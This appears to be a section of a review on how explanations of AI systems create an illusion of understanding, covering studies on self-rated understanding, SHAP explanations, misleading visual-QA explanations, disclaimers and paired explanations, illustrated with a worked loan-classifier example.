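### Doubts that spread to other subjects

Unclear wording can't be the only reason people overrate their understanding, because they also do it when the question is clear. In the second and third experiments of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues told people to rate how well they could describe each step of a process and how it caused the next one. People still lowered their ratings after trying to give that description.

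These experiments mainly tested how explaining one thing affects people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In the first, 240 people rated six devices, explained one and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small, but they also fell for the devices people had not explained. In the other two experiments, with 327 and 264 people, the effect extended to quite different subjects. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper felt they knew less about how snow forms.

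People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, whatever happens in between. Meyers and colleagues therefore gave control groups a passage describing a bedroom instead of the explanation task. One weakness is that the groups ended up different sizes, probably because some people gave up when they had to write an explanation. If those who stayed were more inclined to question themselves, the dropouts would exaggerate the effect. The researchers doubt that they did, because the third experiment had a larger imbalance but a smaller effect.

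These results suggest that failing to explain one thing makes people feel less knowledgeable in general. They challenge the usual account of the illusion, in which people try to explain something, discover gaps in their knowledge of it and correct their rating. That account doesn't fit here because thinking about a zipper doesn't reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow.

The Waterloo thesis argues that both things happen. It used ChatGPT to grade people's explanations. The further an explanation fell short of a person's first rating, the more that person lowered their rating of the explained item. Ratings of the other items also dropped, but not in this pattern, so only the drop for the explained item reflects what people found out about their own knowledge. The thesis also reports that the illusion disappeared when the list included common procedures, so adding a few easy items could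 change a researcher's conclusion about the same people.

### A loan model with its reasons shaded in

Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI explanations, first by observing 40 people and then with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The system was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the answer. It used seven facts about each request, such as the borrower's education and credit history, and the website shaded each fact according to its SHAP score.

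SHAP scores explain one prediction at a time, so the participants had to work out for themselves how the system behaved in general. The researchers expected them to feel they understood it after seeing the explanations, and to become less sure after being examined on it. The participants' sense of understanding did fall after the examination.

Chromik and colleagues relate this to two of the original causes. A lender who has read the shaded requests knows which facts the system uses and how they affected some of the predictions, much as a cyclist can name the pedals and the chain. But how much a fact matters for a particular borrower can depend heavily on the other facts, which a single score for each fact doesn't show. Lenders may also have inferred a general rule from a few requests and noticed the exceptions only when they had to state it.

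The work by Meyers and colleagues makes any such drop in self-rated understanding harder to interpret. Part of the drop may come from gaps that people noticed in their picture of the system, and part from a general loss of confidence or a habit of giving a higher rating the first time. Researchers could separate these causes by having a second group rate itself twice without an examination, and by asking everyone to rate their understanding of something unrelated, such as a zipper, before and after. If the zipper ratings fall as much as the AI system ratings, the examination has revealed little about people's understanding of the system.

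### Systems that could not see colour

An explanation can also make people overestimate what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. They secretly gave the systems some of the pictures in greyscale, while the people judging the answers saw every picture in colour. When asked "What season is it?" about the colour version of one photograph, a system answered "summer" and gave the green grass as its reason. For the greyscale version, it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

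The researchers used only pictures that a system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so that they knew what had caused each mistake. They recruited 160 people, of whom half saw only the answers and the other half also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 items. The table shows the average ratings for the greyscale pictures, from 1 to 5, across the systems and picture sets:

| What people rated | Answers only | With explanations |
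|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, although all the answers were wrong. The median rating for overall competence went from 1 to 2. Some of the increases may have been justified, because the systems could still make out shapes in greyscale and an explanation might reveal this. The increase for colour is the clearest mistake, because explanations that exposed the fault should have lowered that rating.

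The system correctly wrote that the trees in the photograph were green, presumably guessing the colour because trees usually are. Someone who reads a correct remark about colour reasonably concludes that the system can see colours, so the fault lies mainly in the explanation. Sieker and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise explanations that are faithful to the system's actual reasoning over ones that sound plausible.

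Participants also had little chance to form a mental model of any one system. Their 32 items came from several systems and mixed colour with greyscale, so an intermittent fault may have looked like bad luck. The systems were small research models, much weaker than current ones. But in 2026, Schuff and colleagues found a similar mismatch in which explanations changed how predictable a classifier felt without improving people's predictions.

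### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

Even a truthful explanation can leave people with false beliefs, because they add things it doesn't contain. Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in explanations of language models from their own understanding of the world. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often people do something similar with simpler models.

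Researchers showed 200 people in Britain four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The first was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The second was a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied and the rest stayed the same. The third was a counterfactual, and the fourth was the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree. Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different patient, so that people could not combine them.

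For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer". For instance, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the length of a bar doesn't show the direction of a measurement's effect.

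| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression results. Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised that it left the question open.

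Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more likely to mislead. The map and the bar chart fit this description, but the study compared only four explanations, and each came with different statements. The pattern also did not hold for individuals, since people who were right about more of the stated information did not do significantly better or worse on what the explanations left open.

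The quiz itself may have encouraged over-reading, since people expect a question to have an answer. "Cannot infer" was the right answer half the time, but people chose it for fewer than two of the eight statements on average. A refused loan applicant isn't taking a quiz but badly wants to know what to do next, which could have the same effect.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30: "If your debt had been 20, we would have approved the loan." The lender could test what the applicant makes of this letter with statements like these:

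| Statement | Does the letter settle it? | Is it true of the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| "With my income and a debt of 20, I would get the loan." | Yes | Yes, the score is 30. |
| "Nobody with a debt above 20 gets a loan." | No | No, an income of 60 and a debt of 60 also score 30. |
| "Everybody with a debt of 20 gets a loan." | No | No, an income of 35 and a debt of 20 score 25. |
| "Debt matters more than income." | No | No, a thousand of income counts twice as much as a thousand of debt. |
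| "With my income, a debt of 21 would be too high." | No | Yes, the score is 29.5. |

An applicant who takes 20 as a general limit makes the second mistake and possibly the third. If a better job raises their income to 60, they may spend years paying off a debt that no longer disqualifies them. If they tell a friend who earns 35 about the supposed limit, the friend will apply with false hopes. The last statement is true, but an applicant who believes it because of the letter is still guessing, and guessing correctly may make them more confident in the limit.

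### Whether analogies make it worse

An analogy could easily add to this false confidence, because people feel they understand a pair of scales. Readers may transfer that feeling to the lender's classifier before they have worked out which pan the debt goes in. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes a similar error in physics, where learners assume that understanding what they can observe means they also understand the mechanism behind it. Keil mentions evidence that people get "rushes" of insight when their understanding has not increased.

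The studies of AI-written analogies give this worry some support. The analogies made both high-school students and adult learners more confident, and only part of that confidence was justified. Familiarity doesn't always produce a feeling of understanding, though. People who read about birds' beaks while judging skin lesions often complained that they could not see the connection.

Structure-mapping theory says that comparison draws attention to relations, so comparing things might deepen people's explanations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this in the same experiment that tested the wording of the question. After the first rating, some students listed things that were similar to a zipper or an air pump but lacked some crucial feature, and put them into sentences stating the similarities and differences. Others only described what the object looked like. Everyone then explained how it worked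 and rated themselves again.

The researchers expected the comparisons to improve students' explanations and so raise their later ratings. Instead, ratings fell further among the students who had made comparisons. The effect was clear for the zipper but not significant for the air pump. The combined analysis of both objects apparently treated each student's two sets of ratings as coming from different people, which makes its result look more certain than it is.

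Silk-Eglit and Kurtz say the explanations remained shallow, and the students' lists suggest why. The students wrote that buttons, Velcro and staples also hold things together, but seldom explained how any of them does it. In Gentner's terms, they matched a single relation rather than a connected system of causes. However, no independent judges graded the explanations, so the evidence that they were shallow comes from the students' own ratings.

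The students made their comparisons after the first rating, so the comparisons could not have inflated it. The gap widened because the students rated their knowledge lower at the end. They may have written explanations as good as the others' but become more aware of what was missing, or the harder task may have discouraged them, so a larger drop in ratings does not always indicate a larger illusion.

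None of these experiments tested whether an analogy for an AI system increases people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding. A lender comparing the scales analogy with the rule alone could test this by asking both groups to rate their understanding before they predict any decisions. If the analogy raised the ratings but did not improve the predictions, people would have mistaken their familiarity with scales for an understanding of the system.

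### Asking people to explain before they rate

The simplest remedy is to change the order of the questions. Many studies ask people how well they understand a system right after they read an explanation, before they have had a chance to test their understanding. Chromik and colleagues point out that such one-off ratings give people little reason to reflect. Ratings should be more realistic if researchers first have people predict a few outputs or explain the system in their own words. It would also help to ask about the mechanism, for example, "How well could you describe, step by step, how the lender reaches a decision?"

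This makes the ratings more accurate but does not improve understanding. A participant whose rating drops from 6 to 4 has learned nothing new about the classifier. The lower rating is useful if it leads them to reread the explanation or ask a question, but the experiments on zippers did not measure whether it does.

Showing people how little they understand could also have an unwanted effect. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain an economic issue changed their opinions more after hearing the consensus of professional economists than after hearing the same view from members of the public. This happened even if they had failed to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists about trade is sensible, but a loan officer who has just discovered how little she knows may defer in the same way to the AI system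 she is supposed to check.

Not everyone needs a deep understanding. Keil argues that scientists manage with large gaps in their knowledge because they know whom to rely on. Most researchers who use brain scanners, for example, have only a modest grasp of how the signals become an image. By the same reasoning, an applicant doesn't need a full account of the classifier if they know which questions the letter leaves open and whom to ask about them.

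### Stating what an explanation does not cover

A lender could also add a disclaimer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who reads an explanation of one patient's diabetes risk. A disclaimer could tell the doctor that the explanation applies only to this patient and that glucose is not necessarily the most important factor for others.

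Notes about what an explanation leaves out may not be enough, because explanations leave out far more than anyone could list, and a long list would overwhelm readers. Readers might also not know what to do with the information. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that users may skip a passage labelled "limitations" because they expect it to worry them. They also argue that someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may feel they already know how it thinks and stop reading its explanations. Both points are inferred from psychology, not from studies of AI users.

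The lender doesn't need a complete list, and even a complete one can fail, as it did with the woman who still asked whether the music recommender considered the lyrics. Interviews or a short quiz would show which false conclusions applicants draw, and the lender could correct the most common one with a single sentence: "This is not a general limit: with a higher income, you could have a higher debt." That sentence belongs right after the counterfactual, where the applicant is about to draw the wrong conclusion, rather than in a limitations section at the end.

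### Pairing one explanation with another

The 2025 proposal is to correct a likely misreading with a second explanation. A designer first works out what the main explanation states and what people are likely to read into it, and then looks for a partner that meets four conditions:

- Novelty: it adds something the first explanation does not contain.
- Granularity: it can give a broader or more detailed view.
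- Non-redundancy: it repeats little.
- Coherency: it has enough in common with the first for people to connect the two.

Xuan and colleagues propose a formula that covers the first two conditions:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, X. The gain should be large, and the shared amount, which covers the last two conditions, should be small but not zero. So far the formula is more an illustration than a measurement. The paper suggests that H could depend on factors such as the number of features and the length of the explanation, but does not say how to calculate it.

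The main example pairs feature attribution with a counterfactual. Someone who learns that cholesterol contributed most to their predicted risk of a heart attack may wrongly think that lowering cholesterol alone is enough to reduce the risk, although its effect may depend on other factors. A counterfactual could show a combination of small changes that would reduce the risk, such as a little more exercise and slightly lower blood pressure. But someone who saw only the counterfactual might think that exercise and blood pressure matter most, and the attribution corrects that.

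The same pair would help the loan applicant somewhat. Alongside the counterfactual about a debt of 20, the lender could write, "Compared with our average applicant, your income is 10 lower, which took off 10 points, and your debt is 10 higher, which took off 5." This shows that income matters too, and a careful reader could work out that a thousand of income makes up for 2 thousand of debt. But they would have to assume that the same rate applies to everyone, which is true of this classifier but would often be false of a random forest. So the pair could lead readers to infer too much in a new way.

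The one-line rule would work better because it directly rules out the debt limit. The framework advises against pairing rules with counterfactuals, on the grounds that both describe which values lead to which outcome, so they largely repeat each other. But even when two explanations cover the same subject, one can correct what people get wrong about the other. A measure of shared information won't capture this unless it accounts for what readers believe.

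When a classifier is too complicated for a short rule, a second case may be enough: "If your debt had been 20, we would have approved the loan. We would also approve someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 60." The second sentence clearly contradicts a debt limit of 20, though some applicants may now wonder whether the lender allows a debt as large as the income. It does not always do so, because an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 scores only 20, which is too low for approval.

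Xuan and colleagues left user studies to future work, including a comparison between paired explanations and plain disclaimers. They also want to check whether two explanations demand too much of the reader. That concern is reasonable, because people in the tank game who received both kinds of explanation predicted some decisions worse than people who received none. The lender could run a small version of the comparison by sending some applicants the counterfactual alone, others the counterfactual with the sentence about limits, and others the counterfactual with the second case. All would then judge the five statements in the table, with "the letter doesn't say" as one possible answer.
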